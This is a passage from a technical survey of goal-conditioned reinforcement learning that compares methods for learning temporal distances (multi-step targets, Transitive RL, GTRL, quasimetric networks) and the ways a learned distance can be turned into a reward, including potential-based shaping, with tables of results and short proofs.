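| 10 | 100 | 10 steps |
| 100 | 10 | 1 step |

Longer steps also reduce the shortening caused by the minimum over actions. In the earlier example with five equally good actions, one-step updates lowered the estimate of a 20-step distance to about 8.4. With *n* = 10, the updates take the minimum only twice over that distance, and the estimate is about 18.8.

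The drawback of longer steps is that the update treats the *n* recorded steps as if they were optimal. Suppose a robot is 30 steps from its goal. Its first step is in the right direction, but it then wanders and is still 28 steps away after ten steps. The ten-step target for that first action is 10 + 28 = 38, although the true distance is 30. One-step updates would leave out the detour because they choose the best action again at every state along the way, whereas the ten-step target does so only after the tenth step. A larger *n* therefore replaces estimates that are too short with estimates that may be too long, and it adds the noise of *n* random steps. It works well when the recorded segments are nearly optimal, as many were in the combination-lock experiment of Park and colleagues.

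Multi-step targets also shorten the chain only by a fixed factor, so a task ten times as long still needs ten times as many links. They also require choosing *n*, and *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025), which tried six values between 1 and 100 on three long robot tasks, found that *n* needed careful tuning for each task.

### Joining two halves of a trip

Their own method builds a long distance from two shorter ones. In a deterministic world, a trip from *s* to *g* through a midpoint *w* is never shorter than the best direct trip, and it is equally short if *w* lies on a shortest route. An agent can therefore compute distances by searching for the best midpoint, an idea that goes back to Kaelbling's work in 1993:

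$$d(s,g) \leftarrow \min_w \big[d(s,w) + d(w,g)\big].$$

The distance from a state to itself stays fixed at 0 and the distance between neighbours at 1. If all other distances start at infinity, the first round of updates finds every distance of 2 steps, the second every distance up to 4, and the third every distance up to 8. The longest distance found doubles each round, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 steps, while one-step updates need about a thousand.

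The doubling depends on cutting each trip in the middle. Park and colleagues cut at a random point instead, and prove that the number of rounds still grows only with the logarithm of the distance. After a random cut, the longer piece is on average at most three quarters of the trip. Cutting 1,000 steps down to single steps therefore takes on average at most about 24 successive cuts (log 1,000 / log(4/3)).

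Fewer rounds do not guarantee a smaller error, however, because each new estimate includes the errors of both halves. Suppose that every fitted distance comes out 0.1 steps below its target. The estimate for 2 steps is then 0.1 too short, the one for 4 steps is 0.3 too short, and the one for 1,024 steps is 102 too short, the same error as with one-step updates. Joining halves reduces the error when the fitting error grows with the distance. If every fit comes out 1% below its target, ten rounds of joining halves give an estimate of 926 for 1,024 steps. One-step updates would never get beyond 99 steps, because there the 1% lost in each update cancels the step it adds. Networks probably fit long distances less accurately than short ones, so the second case is closer to practice.

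### Why the choice of midpoint has to be restricted

Taking the minimum over all possible midpoints underestimates distances far more than taking it over actions. An agent may have five sensible actions but thousands of possible midpoints, and one falsely short distance is enough to set the minimum. If 1,000 midpoints are equally good and each half has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 steps, the shortest sum is on average about 2.3 steps too short. With five actions, the same noise shortened the distance by only 0.58 steps per update. Later estimates then add two of these shortened distances, one for each half.

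Transitive RL stores the value *V* = γ^*d* instead of the distance *d*, so adding two distances becomes multiplying two values. A distance that is too short becomes a value that is too high. Earlier methods tried to control this overestimation by taking targets from an older copy of the network, or by training a second network to propose the midpoint. Without extra planning, such methods had worked only in small two-dimensional worlds.

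Transitive RL makes three changes. It takes the midpoint from the same recording as the start and the goal. If a recording passes through *s*, *w* and *g* in that order, with action *a* taken at *s* and action *b* at *w*, the target is

$$Q_\theta(s,a,g) \leftarrow Q_{\bar\theta}(s,a,w)\times Q_{\bar\theta}(w,b,g),$$

where $Q_{\bar\theta}$ is the target network. If either half is at most one step long, its exact value replaces the network's output.

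Secondly, it replaces the maximum with *expectile regression*, which gives errors a weight of 0.7 when the prediction is below the target and 0.3 when it is above. If two midpoints give values of 0.8 and 0.6 equally often, ordinary regression gives 0.70 and a maximum gives 0.80. The expectile is 0.74, so the better midpoint counts for more, but a single outlier can't determine the result.

The third change gives pairs less weight in training the farther apart they are estimated to be, roughly in inverse proportion to that distance, because long estimates depend on short ones. This weighting often helped on smaller tasks, but Park and colleagues switched it off for the three long tasks. Choosing midpoints at random instead of from the same recording substantially reduced success. Replacing the expectile with a plain average made little difference in a medium-sized maze but made results much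 worse in a giant one.

Transitive RL can miss shortcuts because it restricts the midpoint. In the earlier example with the doorway W, the only recording from S to G doesn't pass through W, so Transitive RL never uses W as a midpoint for this pair. With a table of estimates, its distance from S to G would stay at 20 steps, whereas one-step bootstrapping finds the 7-step route. A neural network may still find the shorter route by generalising from similar states.

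Using midpoints also requires goals to be complete states, because a midpoint is the goal of one half of the path and the start of the other. In many tasks the goal is only part of a state, such as a position in a maze, so Park and colleagues train an extra network to reproduce the learned values for these partial goals.

### The comparison on a billion transitions

The main test uses the billion-transition datasets from the combination-lock study. The tasks are the giant humanoid maze, where the robot has 21 controllable joints and up to 4,000 steps per test, and the button puzzle in two sizes, with 4 × 5 and 4 × 6 buttons. Park and colleagues kept the networks, the relabelling of goals and the way of training the policy the same for one-step TD, Monte Carlo and Transitive RL, and tuned only how closely the policy imitates the data. The success rates are averages over five goals and four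 training runs:

| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Midpoint from any recording, hard maximum | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 2% | 79% |
| Puzzle 4 × 5 | 19% | 47% | 0% | 97% |
| Puzzle 4 × 6 | 13% | 37% | 0% | 51% |

One-step bootstrapping and joining halves without the restrictions both did badly on all three tasks. Monte Carlo matched Transitive RL in the maze but not on the puzzles, perhaps because the data differ. The maze data come from a robot walking to random places, so the recorded step counts are probably not much higher than necessary. The puzzle data come from random button presses, many of which do nothing for any particular goal, so the step counts greatly exaggerate the distance. Transitive RL can shorten a recorded route by replacing parts of it with quicker ones from other recordings.

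Results for individual goals fit this explanation. On the smaller puzzle, Monte Carlo always reached the first goal but reached two others only 8% of the time, while Transitive RL reached each of the five at least 88% of the time. In the maze, Transitive RL did better than Monte Carlo on the last two goals but much worse on the third, where it scored 44% to Monte Carlo's 83%. Neither method reached the fifth goal of the larger puzzle.

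In this comparison, multi-step TD with the best *n* for each task did about as well as Transitive RL, so the advantage of joining halves on these tasks is that it doesn't require a search for *n*. Transitive RL's advantage over other methods also depends on the task and the amount of data. OGBench is a standard collection of simulated goal-reaching tasks with fixed datasets. On ten of its tasks, with only one or two million transitions each, Transitive RL averaged 55% and implicit Q-learning, a one-step method, averaged 54%. In a large ant maze, Transitive RL reached 46% of goals and contrastive learning reached 85%.

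### GTRL and random transitions

Transitive RL assumes that the agent can repeat any recorded transition at will. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails because a teleporter sends the agent to A or B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B, so with γ = 0.99 the correct value corresponds to a distance of 6.4 steps. But some recordings contain the transition to A, and the exact midpoint update with a full maximum treats it as one the agent can choose. The update therefore gives a distance of 2 steps, the length of the route through A, and more data do not correct the error.

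The second weakness they point out is that a state and a later goal have no midpoint between them if no recording contains both, so the pair never receives a training target. The network's output for such a pair depends entirely on generalisation.

GTRL, published in September 2026, addresses both problems by bringing back one-step bootstrapping:

1. Half of the training goals come from anywhere in the dataset. For these, the target is γ times the target network's value at the next recorded state and action. Ordinary regression averages this target over the different places where an action led.
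2. For a goal later in the same recording, the method computes both the midpoint target and the one-step target and uses the larger.
3. Goals taken from a recording's own future are biased towards lucky outcomes, so each such example receives the weight *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) / (γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*, *g*)), within limits. In the teleporter example, the weight for the goal is about 0.96 after a jump to A and 1.05 after a jump to B.

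On four maze tasks with random teleporters, GTRL averaged 42.2% success and Transitive RL 32.5%. On five tasks where the agent has to combine short recordings, the averages were 35.2% and 9.8%. On the ten standard deterministic tasks, they were 72.7% and 55.2%.

GTRL was designed to handle randomness, but its gains were larger on the deterministic tasks. Taking goals only from the same recording reduced success by up to 61 percentage points on deterministic tasks and 20 on random ones, while removing the weights for lucky outcomes had a much smaller effect. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on pairs that Transitive RL does not use.

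Chowdhury and colleagues prove that GTRL's value lies between that of the policy that collected the data and that of the luckiest route. The best achievable value lies between the same two limits, but the proof does not show how close GTRL gets to it. Pairs that no recording connects also still depend on long chains of one-step updates. Chowdhury and colleagues did not test GTRL on the three tasks with a billion transitions each, where such chains would be most harmful.

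### Building the triangle inequality into the network

Instead of using the triangle inequality to compute targets, researchers can choose a network whose outputs always obey it. Quasimetric RL, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2023, does this and needs no bootstrapped targets. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, write its objective as

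$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\big[d_\theta(s,g)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad d_\theta(s,s') \le 1 \text{ for every recorded transition } s \to s'.$$

Training keeps neighbours within one step of each other and pushes all other states as far apart as possible. Take four states and two recordings, A → B → C and C → D → A. The four recorded transitions limit four distances to 1 step. The triangle inequality then limits the others. The distance from A to D, for example, can be at most the sum of the distances from A to B, B to C and C to D, which is 3. Pushing the states apart raises every distance to its limit:

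| From | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

These are the shortest distances in both directions, although neither recording goes from A to D. An ordinary network would fail here because nothing would connect its output for A and D with the recorded transitions, so training would push that distance up indefinitely.

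In practice the network satisfies the constraints only approximately. If every one-step distance rises to 1.05, a 1,000-step distance rises to at most 1,050. When all distances grow by the same 5%, their order doesn't change, so this error is much less harmful than the errors that bootstrapping passes along a chain.

Quasimetric RL does not correct the error from random transitions. Its constraint allows a distance of at most 1 for every transition in the data, including a lucky jump, so the method also puts the goal in the teleporter example 2 steps away. On the four teleporter tasks in the GTRL experiments, it averaged 14.2%, the lowest of ten methods.

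### Two network forms: MRN and IQE

Both common designs first turn each state into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and then compute a distance from two embeddings *x* and *y* with a fixed formula. The *Metric Residual Network* (MRN) adds a directional part and a symmetric part:

$$d_{\text{MRN}}(x,y) = \max_m \max(0,\,x_m-y_m) + \lVert x-y\rVert_2.$$

For *x* = (0, 2, 5) and *y* = (3, 4, 4), the directional part is 1 from *x* to *y* and 3 from *y* to *x*. The symmetric part is 3.74 both ways, so the total distance is 4.74 from *x* to *y* and 6.74 from *y* to *x*. Each part satisfies the triangle inequality, so their sum does too. Full-size versions split the embedding into several groups and average the results.

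If both parts use the same numbers, as in this formula, the directional part can't exceed the symmetric one. The distance one way is then at most twice the distance back, so the formula can't represent a ledge that takes one step to descend and nine to climb. Giving each part its own numbers removes this limit, as does leaving out the symmetric part.

The *Interval Quasimetric Embedding* (IQE), which Quasimetric RL uses, marks the interval from *x*<sub>m</sub> to *y*<sub>m</sub> on a line wherever *y*<sub>m</sub> is larger than *x*<sub>m</sub>. The distance is the total length marked, with overlaps counted once. From *x* to *y* in the same example, the intervals run from 0 to 3 and from 2 to 4, so the distance is 4. From *y* to *x*, the only interval runs from 4 to 5, so the distance is 1. A detour through a third state marks at least as much of the line as the direct route, so the triangle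 inequality holds. Full-size versions again combine several such measurements.

A network whose formula guarantees the triangle inequality can still give inaccurate distances. Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning*, note that the approximation error of such networks grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. The humanoid's state in these tasks has 69 dimensions.

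### Quasimetrics for random transitions and longer steps

*Temporal Metric Distillation* (Myers et al., 2025) drops the assumption that transitions are deterministic. It uses an MRN-type network to learn the successor distance, which includes the risk of failure. Contrastive learning first estimates this distance for the policy that collected the data. Two conditions then move the estimate towards the distance for the best policy.

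One condition treats a state together with a chosen action as a point of its own, and sets the distance from *s* to (*s*, *a*) to zero, since choosing an action takes no time. By the triangle inequality, the distance from *s* to the goal is then at most the distance from (*s*, *a*), for every action *a*. The network obtains a limit set by the best action without computing a minimum. The other condition is a one-step update that averages over the possible next states:

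$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} \leftarrow \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big].$$

The method averages over outcomes, so it weights a lucky transition by how often that transition occurs. Myers and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the best policy's successor distance even when transitions are random, provided the data cover every state and action.

On data recorded by an exploring robot in an ant maze with teleporters, Temporal Metric Distillation reached 49.6% of goals and Quasimetric RL reached 2.3%. On short recordings from a point-robot maze with teleporters, they reached 29.3% and 8.6%, but an ordinary bootstrapped method that learns state values reached 44.4%. On OGBench's standard dataset for the giant humanoid maze, Temporal Metric Distillation reached only 9.2%. Its one-step update still passes information slowly when goals are far away.

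*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* combines longer steps with a quasimetric network. Its method, MQE, uses the same kind of update but looks *k* steps ahead in the recording and multiplies by γ^*k*. It sets *k* to 1 in a fifth of the cases and otherwise draws it at random, with an average of about 20. In the giant humanoid maze with short recordings, this mixture gave the following results compared with other choices:

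| Steps before bootstrapping | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0% |
| Always 50 | 1.7% |
| Any number from 1 to 50, equally likely | 17.8% |
| Random, mostly short, without the extra single steps | 22.1% |
| Random, mostly short, with the extra single steps | 26.5% |

This comparison isolates the effect of the number of steps, because nothing else changes. One-step updates failed on this task even with a quasimetric network, and using one fixed long step was hardly better. Temporal Metric Distillation scored 6.3% on the same task.

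MQE also reached 27.6% of goals in an ant maze that takes up to 4,000 steps to cross, after training on recordings only four metres long. No other method in that test exceeded 0.5%. With MQE, a real robot arm trained on recordings that each move a single object moved two objects in sequence in 10 of 15 attempts and four objects in 2 of 15. The best competing method succeeded in 6 and 0 attempts, respectively. On most manipulation tasks from camera images, however, a hierarchical method did better than MQE. On a button puzzle, for example, it scored 60% and MQE scored 18%.

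MQE's greater reach comes with a weaker guarantee. The proof shows only that the new policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data, not that it is the best possible.

### Constraining the slope of the distance

Quasimetric RL learns about local movement only from recorded transitions. Giammarino and Qureshi instead constrain how fast the distance changes from place to place. If an agent can move at speed 1 in any direction, the best direction is the one in which the distance to the goal falls fastest, and it should fall by 1 per unit of time. The slope must therefore satisfy

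$$\lVert \nabla_s d(s,g) \rVert = 1,$$

which physicists call the *Eikonal equation*. Training needs only samples of states and goals, without any transitions between them. A point robot in a maze fits the assumption well. In a giant maze, the Eikonal version reached 82% of goals and Quasimetric RL 69%, and the share of time spent touching walls fell from 60% to 18%.

The Eikonal version alone reached only 8% of goals in the giant maze with an ant robot, which can't move its body and joints freely in every direction. Giammarino and Qureshi raised success to 59% by learning the distance over the robot's position in the maze instead of its full state. A high-level policy uses this distance to pick nearby waypoints, and a low-level policy with a bootstrapped value function moves the legs. On a task that involved moving a single cube, the same method scored 12%, against 32% for contrastive learning.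 Contact with an object changes the distance abruptly, which conflicts with the smooth slope that the method assumes.

Yamada and colleagues replace the assumption of equal speed in all directions with an estimate of where the agent can get in *k* steps. They consider several steps because some movements are impossible in one. A car can't move directly sideways, for example, but it can end up slightly to the side by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. Their method, ReQRL, fits a linear model of the agent's movements to the data and uses it to estimate which displacements are possible in *k* steps. It then requires the predicted distance to fall by exactly *k* steps for the best of these displacements. Near walls, a second constraint discourages slopes in the predicted distance that would lead the agent into them.

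Yamada and colleagues compared the three quasimetric methods, along with several methods that don't use quasimetrics, on OGBench mazes:

| Maze and recordings | Quasimetric RL | Eikonal, hierarchical | ReQRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant, long recordings | 0% | 56% | 77% | 47% |
| Ant, giant, short recordings | 0% | 41% | 67% | 72% |
| Ant, large, exploratory recordings | 0% | 9% | 83% | 92% |
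| Humanoid, giant, long recordings | 1% | 80% | 86% | 95% |
| Humanoid, giant, short recordings | 0% | 66% | 79% | 83% |

ReQRL clearly improves on the earlier quasimetric methods, but another kind of method did better on four of these five tasks. When a car had to drive through a giant maze, where combined movements matter most, ReQRL reached 60% of goals, compared with 13% for the Eikonal method and 40% for the best other method. ReQRL, too, learns its distance over coordinates that the researchers choose and leaves the detailed movements to a low-level policy with a bootstrapped value function.

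### How far the results can be compared

On the three tasks with billion-transition datasets, Park and colleagues measured success rates of 3%, 0% and 0% for Quasimetric RL. Randomness can't explain these low rates, since the tasks are deterministic and so meet the method's main assumption. A shortage of data can't explain them either, since Yamada and colleagues measured 1% in the same giant humanoid maze with OGBench's standard dataset, which is hundreds of times smaller.

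The number of dimensions is a more likely cause. Quasimetric RL learned one distance over the humanoid's entire state. The hierarchical methods that did well in that maze learn a distance over position alone, and Giammarino and Qureshi's result in the ant maze rose from 8% to 59% when they made this change. They also added a separate low-level value function at the same time, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of dimensions. A quasimetric over the full state can work to some extent if it learns from longer steps, as in MQE, which reached 46.5% in the giant humanoid maze.

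The later gains don't contradict the poor results on the billion-transition tasks, because nobody has tested the successors on those tasks. Most of the evidence for the successors comes from mazes, where position is an obvious low-dimensional summary of the state, while a button puzzle has no such summary. Transitive RL's best results come from huge datasets, but in a large humanoid maze with two million transitions it reached 8% of goals. GTRL reached 41%, and ReQRL reached 82% with its hierarchy of policies.

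| Method | Deterministic transitions assumed? | Data in the main tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step targets | No | Up to a billion transitions | Trusts recorded segments; *n* needs tuning |
| Transitive RL | Yes | A billion, and one to two million | No targets for pairs that no recording connects |
| GTRL | No, but no proof that it finds the best value | One to two million | One-step chains for unconnected pairs |
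| Quasimetric RL | Yes | Both sizes | Weak with high-dimensional states |
| Temporal Metric Distillation | No, but needs full coverage | Standard OGBench | Slow one-step updates |
| MQE | No | Standard OGBench, plus a real robot | Guaranteed only to match the recorded policy |
| Eikonal, hierarchical | Yes, in its theory | Standard OGBench | Assumes equal speed in all directions |
| ReQRL | Yes | Standard OGBench | Needs hand-chosen coordinates and a model of movement |

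If a bootstrapped learner is already in place and the recorded trajectories are reasonably direct, a multi-step target is the easiest remedy to try, since it changes one line of the update. Transitive RL makes more sense when a large, deterministic dataset contains many roundabout routes. For navigation with a known position, there is strong evidence for using a quasimetric over that position. When outcomes are random, Transitive RL and Quasimetric RL can treat a lucky outcome as a short route, so methods that average over possible outcomes are the remaining choice. Even the best of these reached fewer than half the goals, on average, in the teleporter mazes of the GTRL study.

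## Turning the distance into a reward

A learned distance assigns a number to each pair of states. To train a policy, researchers have to turn that number into a reward or a rule for choosing actions, and there are five main ways to do this. All five lead to much the same behaviour when the distance is exact. When it isn't, the same error may keep the agent in the wrong place forever under one method and only delay it under another.

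### Five ways to use a distance

Suppose an action takes the agent from *s* to *s′* and its goal is *g*.

| Use | Formula |
|---|---|
| Greedy choice | Pick the action with the lowest expected *d*(*s′*, *g*) |
| Negative distance | *r* = −*d*(*s*, *g*) |
| Distance reduction | *r* = *d*(*s*, *g*) − *d*(*s′*, *g*) |
| Threshold | *r* = 0 if *d*(*s′*, *g*) < ε, otherwise −1 |
| Shaped step cost | *r* = −1 + *d*(*s*, *g*) − γ*d*(*s′*, *g*) |

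We assume for now that *d* is the exact shortest-path distance, that taking a given action in a given state always has the same result, and that the agent can stay at the goal.

A greedy agent then always finds a neighbouring state that is one step closer to the goal, so it arrives in the fewest steps without learning about the long term. But it relies completely on how neighbouring states are ordered by distance, so a single state that looks closer than its neighbours is enough to stop it.

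With the negative distance as the reward, the agent minimises the sum of the distances to the goal from the states it visits. If it starts *n* steps away, it can't be closer than *n* − *t* steps after *t* steps. The shortest path reaches this limit at every step, so it has the lowest sum. LEXA also uses this reward. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) gives LEXA's formula, in which the network predicts the step count divided by a constant *H*. This scaling doesn't change the best policy.

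Using the reduction in distance as the reward gives the agent +1 for each step closer to the goal and −1 for each step away. Discounting gives earlier rewards more weight, so the shortest path is again the best. Without discounting, the rewards along any route that reaches the goal add up to the starting distance, so the agent has no incentive to take a shorter route.

Applying a threshold to the distance discards most of its information. The agent still receives −1 per step, which *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes as the benchmark convention, but a learned test of whether the goal is within ε steps replaces the exact test of arrival. The agent takes the shortest path to any state within ε steps of the goal, but gets no guidance until it has found one. Researchers therefore often combine a threshold with another reward. For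 example, *VLD* (2025) trains a navigation agent with a reward for reducing the distance, a penalty at each step until the goal is in view, and a fixed bonus for being close enough to a goal it could see by turning. *VLD* computes this reward from the true geometric distance, so errors in a learned distance can't affect it.

The shaped step cost keeps the reward of −1 per step and uses the distance only to guide learning. It requires a way to check whether the agent has reached the goal that doesn't depend on the distance.

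### Does adding up distances discourage risk?

DDL pays the negative distance because Hartikainen and colleagues wanted to avoid the risky route in the two-route problem, which a greedy agent takes however often it fails. Their appendix argues that minimising the sum of distances solves this:

1. Let each step cost 1, or 0 if the agent is at the goal or in a terminal state, where the episode ends. The distance from a state is the expected discounted sum of the costs from there on.
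2. The policy minimises the discounted sum of these distances. The cost of step 10 is part of the distance measured at step 0, at step 1 and so on up to step 10, so it counts 11 times.
3. In general, the policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(t+1)\,c(s_t)\Big],$$

where *c* is the cost of a step.

Because late steps count for more, the agent avoids routes that occasionally take a very long time. Without discounting, a trip of *T* steps incurs a total penalty of *T*(*T* + 1)/2. The average penalty is 23 for a route that takes 1 step or 9 with equal probability, and 21 for a route that always takes 6 steps. The agent therefore prefers the reliable route, even though it is one step longer on average. Discounted arrival probabilities favour variable routes instead.

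The argument holds for delays but not for the trap, which carries no penalty because it is a terminal state. With γ = 0.99, the total penalty is 1 + 2γ = 2.98 for the risky route, whatever the value of *p*, and 5.92 for the safe route. By the appendix's formula, the agent should therefore take the risky route even if it fails nine times out of ten. If each step in the trap carried a penalty of 1 instead, the agent would take the risky route only if it failed less than about 3 times in 10,000.

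DDL learns a different distance from the one in the appendix, because it averages only over attempts that reach the goal. No trajectory leads from the trap to the goal, so the distance from the trap is undefined, and the reward there is whatever the network extrapolates. If the episode continues after the agent enters the trap, the agent is penalized by that amount at every step. For *p* = 0.1, any output above about 0.02 then makes the safe route better. If the episode ends there, the penalties stop and the risky route is better.

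DDL's protection against risk therefore depends on whether the episode continues after a failure, and on the distance the network predicts from the trap to the goal, for which it has no data. That prediction could be close to zero if the trap resembles the goal, as when a peg is stuck right beside its socket. The simulated experiments had deterministic transitions, so they didn't test this.

### Why repeated improvement ends in shortest paths

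The other appendix argument is about distances measured under a poor policy. Suppose an agent can get from S to the goal G in two steps through A, or in three steps through B and C. Its current policy takes the three-step route, and would take 10 steps to reach G from A. The measured distances to G are 10 from A, 2 from B and 1 from C.

An agent that minimises the sum of these distances still avoids A, since 2 + 1 is less than 10. But its new policy would step directly from A to G, because the sum stops growing at G. When the agent measures the distances again, A is 1 step from G, and the next policy takes the two-step route through A.

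Hartikainen and colleagues prove that this works in general under the ideal conditions described earlier. They first show that no distance grows:

1. Suppose the new policy takes longer than the old one from some states. Of these, pick the one from which the old policy needed the fewest steps, *K*.
2. The new path is longer than *K* steps, but its distances add up to no more than those on the old path, because the new policy is the best one for this reward. So after some number of steps *t*, it must be at a state whose old distance is below *K* − *t*.
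3. From that state the new policy is no slower than the old one, because of how we picked the start. It therefore arrives in fewer than *K* steps in total, which contradicts step 1.

They then show that the distances stop changing only when they are the shortest possible. With one gap in the published proof filled in, the argument is:

1. Suppose a round changes no distances, but some are still too long. Of the states concerned, pick the one with the smallest true distance, *K*. Its measured distance is some larger number *T*.
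2. The right first step leads to a state whose distance is already correct, *K* − 1. An agent that takes this step and then follows the old policy pays *T*, *K* − 1, *K* − 2 and so on.
3. The new policy pays *T*, *T* − 1, *T* − 2 and so on, which is more. It was therefore not the best policy for this reward, which is a contradiction.

In practice, DDL updates the policy and the distance a little at a time, and it fits the distance only to recent trajectories. If the agent never visits A, DDL has no new step counts to correct its estimate of 10.

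### The shaping theorem

*Potential-based shaping* adds a hint to an existing reward without changing which policy is best. Each state gets a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, and each step from *s* to *s′* pays an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that every policy that is optimal with this extra payment is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The shortest proof adds up the extra payments over a trajectory, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does for episodes of finite length:

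1. Each state between the first and the last contributes twice. The agent receives its discounted potential on entering it and pays the same amount on leaving it, so the two cancel.
2. Only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

3. If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, the first term on the right is 0. If the episode never ends, the term shrinks to 0, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.
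4. Every trajectory from *s*₀ therefore receives the same extra total, −Φ(*s*₀). The value of every policy shifts by this amount, so their order stays the same.

The shaping preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is therefore nearly optimal without it.

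For a temporal distance, the natural choice is Φ(*s*) = −*d*(*s*, *g*), which gives the shaped step cost in the table above. The goal has a distance of 0, so its potential is 0 automatically. The other conditions need more care:

- The discount factor in the formula has to be the one the agent uses. If γ is 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a state where rewards stop, which isn't true if the agent can walk in circles forever.
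- The potential has to be 0 wherever an episode ends, including after a fall. Grześ gives an example with two final states. One pays 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other pays 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, the shaped payments are 990 and 109.9, so the agent chooses the wrong one.
- A time limit counts as an ending only if the learner treats it as one. If the learner instead adds its estimate of the rewards that would have followed, the last state keeps its normal potential.
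- The potential has to be bounded, which rules out the infinite distance to an unreachable goal. Replacing *d* with (1 − γ^*d*)/(1 − γ) solves this. At γ = 0.99, this quantity never exceeds 100.
- With hindsight relabelling, both distances in the formula have to refer to the new goal.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the potential being accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that it also holds if the potential changes during training, as a learned distance does.

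Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If nothing is known about the transitions and the original reward, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the main result to Porteus in 1975 and point out that the converse depends on an assumption about the possible transitions.

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so any faults in the original reward remain. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that falls after five steps loses about 5, while one that reaches the goal after 30 steps loses about 26. Falling is therefore the better choice, with or without shaping. The designer has to penalize falling separately, for example by subtracting 100, which is the total an agent would lose if it never reached the goal.

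Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent trained with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that instead uses the potentials as its initial Q-values. Errors in a distance used for shaping therefore act like errors in the initial Q-values, which experience can correct. If the reward is instead the negative distance itself, the errors are part of the objective, and more experience only makes the agent better at pursuing that objective.

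### Why paying for progress is not the same as shaping

The distance reduction is potential-based shaping without the discount factor γ on the next state's potential. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent goes back and forth between two states that are 5 and 4 steps from the goal. The step from 5 to 4 gives a reward of 1. The step back gives −1, but it comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.99. Each cycle therefore adds a return of 0.01, measured from its start.

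Shaping gives an even larger reward for the first cycle, about 0.10, but every route from a distance of 5 collects exactly 5 in total, whether the agent walks to the goal or goes back and forth forever. With the distance reduction, walking to the goal collects 4.90 and going back and forth forever collects 0.50. Walking to the goal is still better here, but because the total depends on the route, the distance reduction can change which policy is best.

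Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the shaping payment into a part for progress and a part paid at every step. Rearranged for distances, their result is

$$d(s,g)-d(s',g) = \underbrace{d(s,g)-\gamma\,d(s',g)}_{\text{shaping}} \;-\; (1-\gamma)\,d(s',g).$$

The shaping part doesn't affect which policy is best, and the rest of the reward is the negative distance multiplied by 1 − γ. With discounting, rewarding the reduction in distance therefore gives the same best policies as rewarding the negative distance, and an error in the distance that misleads an agent under one reward also misleads it under the other.

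Rewarding steps towards the goal without penalising steps away from it is much worse. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist this way in 1998. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Khabibullaev and Dandekar deliberately repeated the mistake in a small grid world, and none of 20 agents learned the task.

### One error under each reward

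Suppose one state is 30 steps from the goal, but the network estimates 2. All its other estimates are correct. The agent is in this state and can either stay there or walk to the goal. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

With the negative distance as the reward, the agent receives −2 for each step it stays, for a discounted return of −2/(1 − 0.99) = −200. If it leaves, it receives −2 once and then −29, −28 and so on up to −1, because the states along the way have correct distances. That discounted return is about −395, so the agent stays forever.

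With a reward of −1 per step, staying has a return of −100 and leaving has a return of −(1 − 0.99³⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about −26, so the agent leaves. Shaping doesn't change this choice, because it adds 2 to both returns, which both start from a state with a potential of −2.

| Use | Return for staying | Return for leaving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | Distance stays at 2 | Distance rises to 29 | Stay |
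| Negative distance | −200 | −395 | Stay |
| Distance reduction | 0 | −2 | Stay |
| Threshold at 3 steps | 0 | −24 | Stay |
| Shaped step cost | −98 | −24 | Leave |

The threshold reward is the same at the decoy as at the goal because the decoy's learned distance of 2 is below the threshold of 3. With a threshold of 2 or less, the agent would leave the decoy, since errors in the learned distance affect this reward only when they cross the threshold. But the learned distances can drift across the threshold as training continues.

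When the reward is the negative distance, the discount factor determines how large the network's error must be for the agent to stay at the decoy. At γ = 0.99, the agent stays only if the network estimates that the decoy is less than about 4 steps from the goal. At γ = 0.97, any estimate below 10 is enough, and at γ = 0.9, any estimate below 20. The limit rises because a lower discount factor gives less weight to the later part of the walk, where the distances become small. The same limits apply when the reward is the distance reduction.

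Shaping protects the agent only if it can recognise the goal without using the learned distance. If the reward of −1 per step stops as soon as the learned distance falls below 3, the decoy counts as the goal again.

### Shaping and the speed of learning

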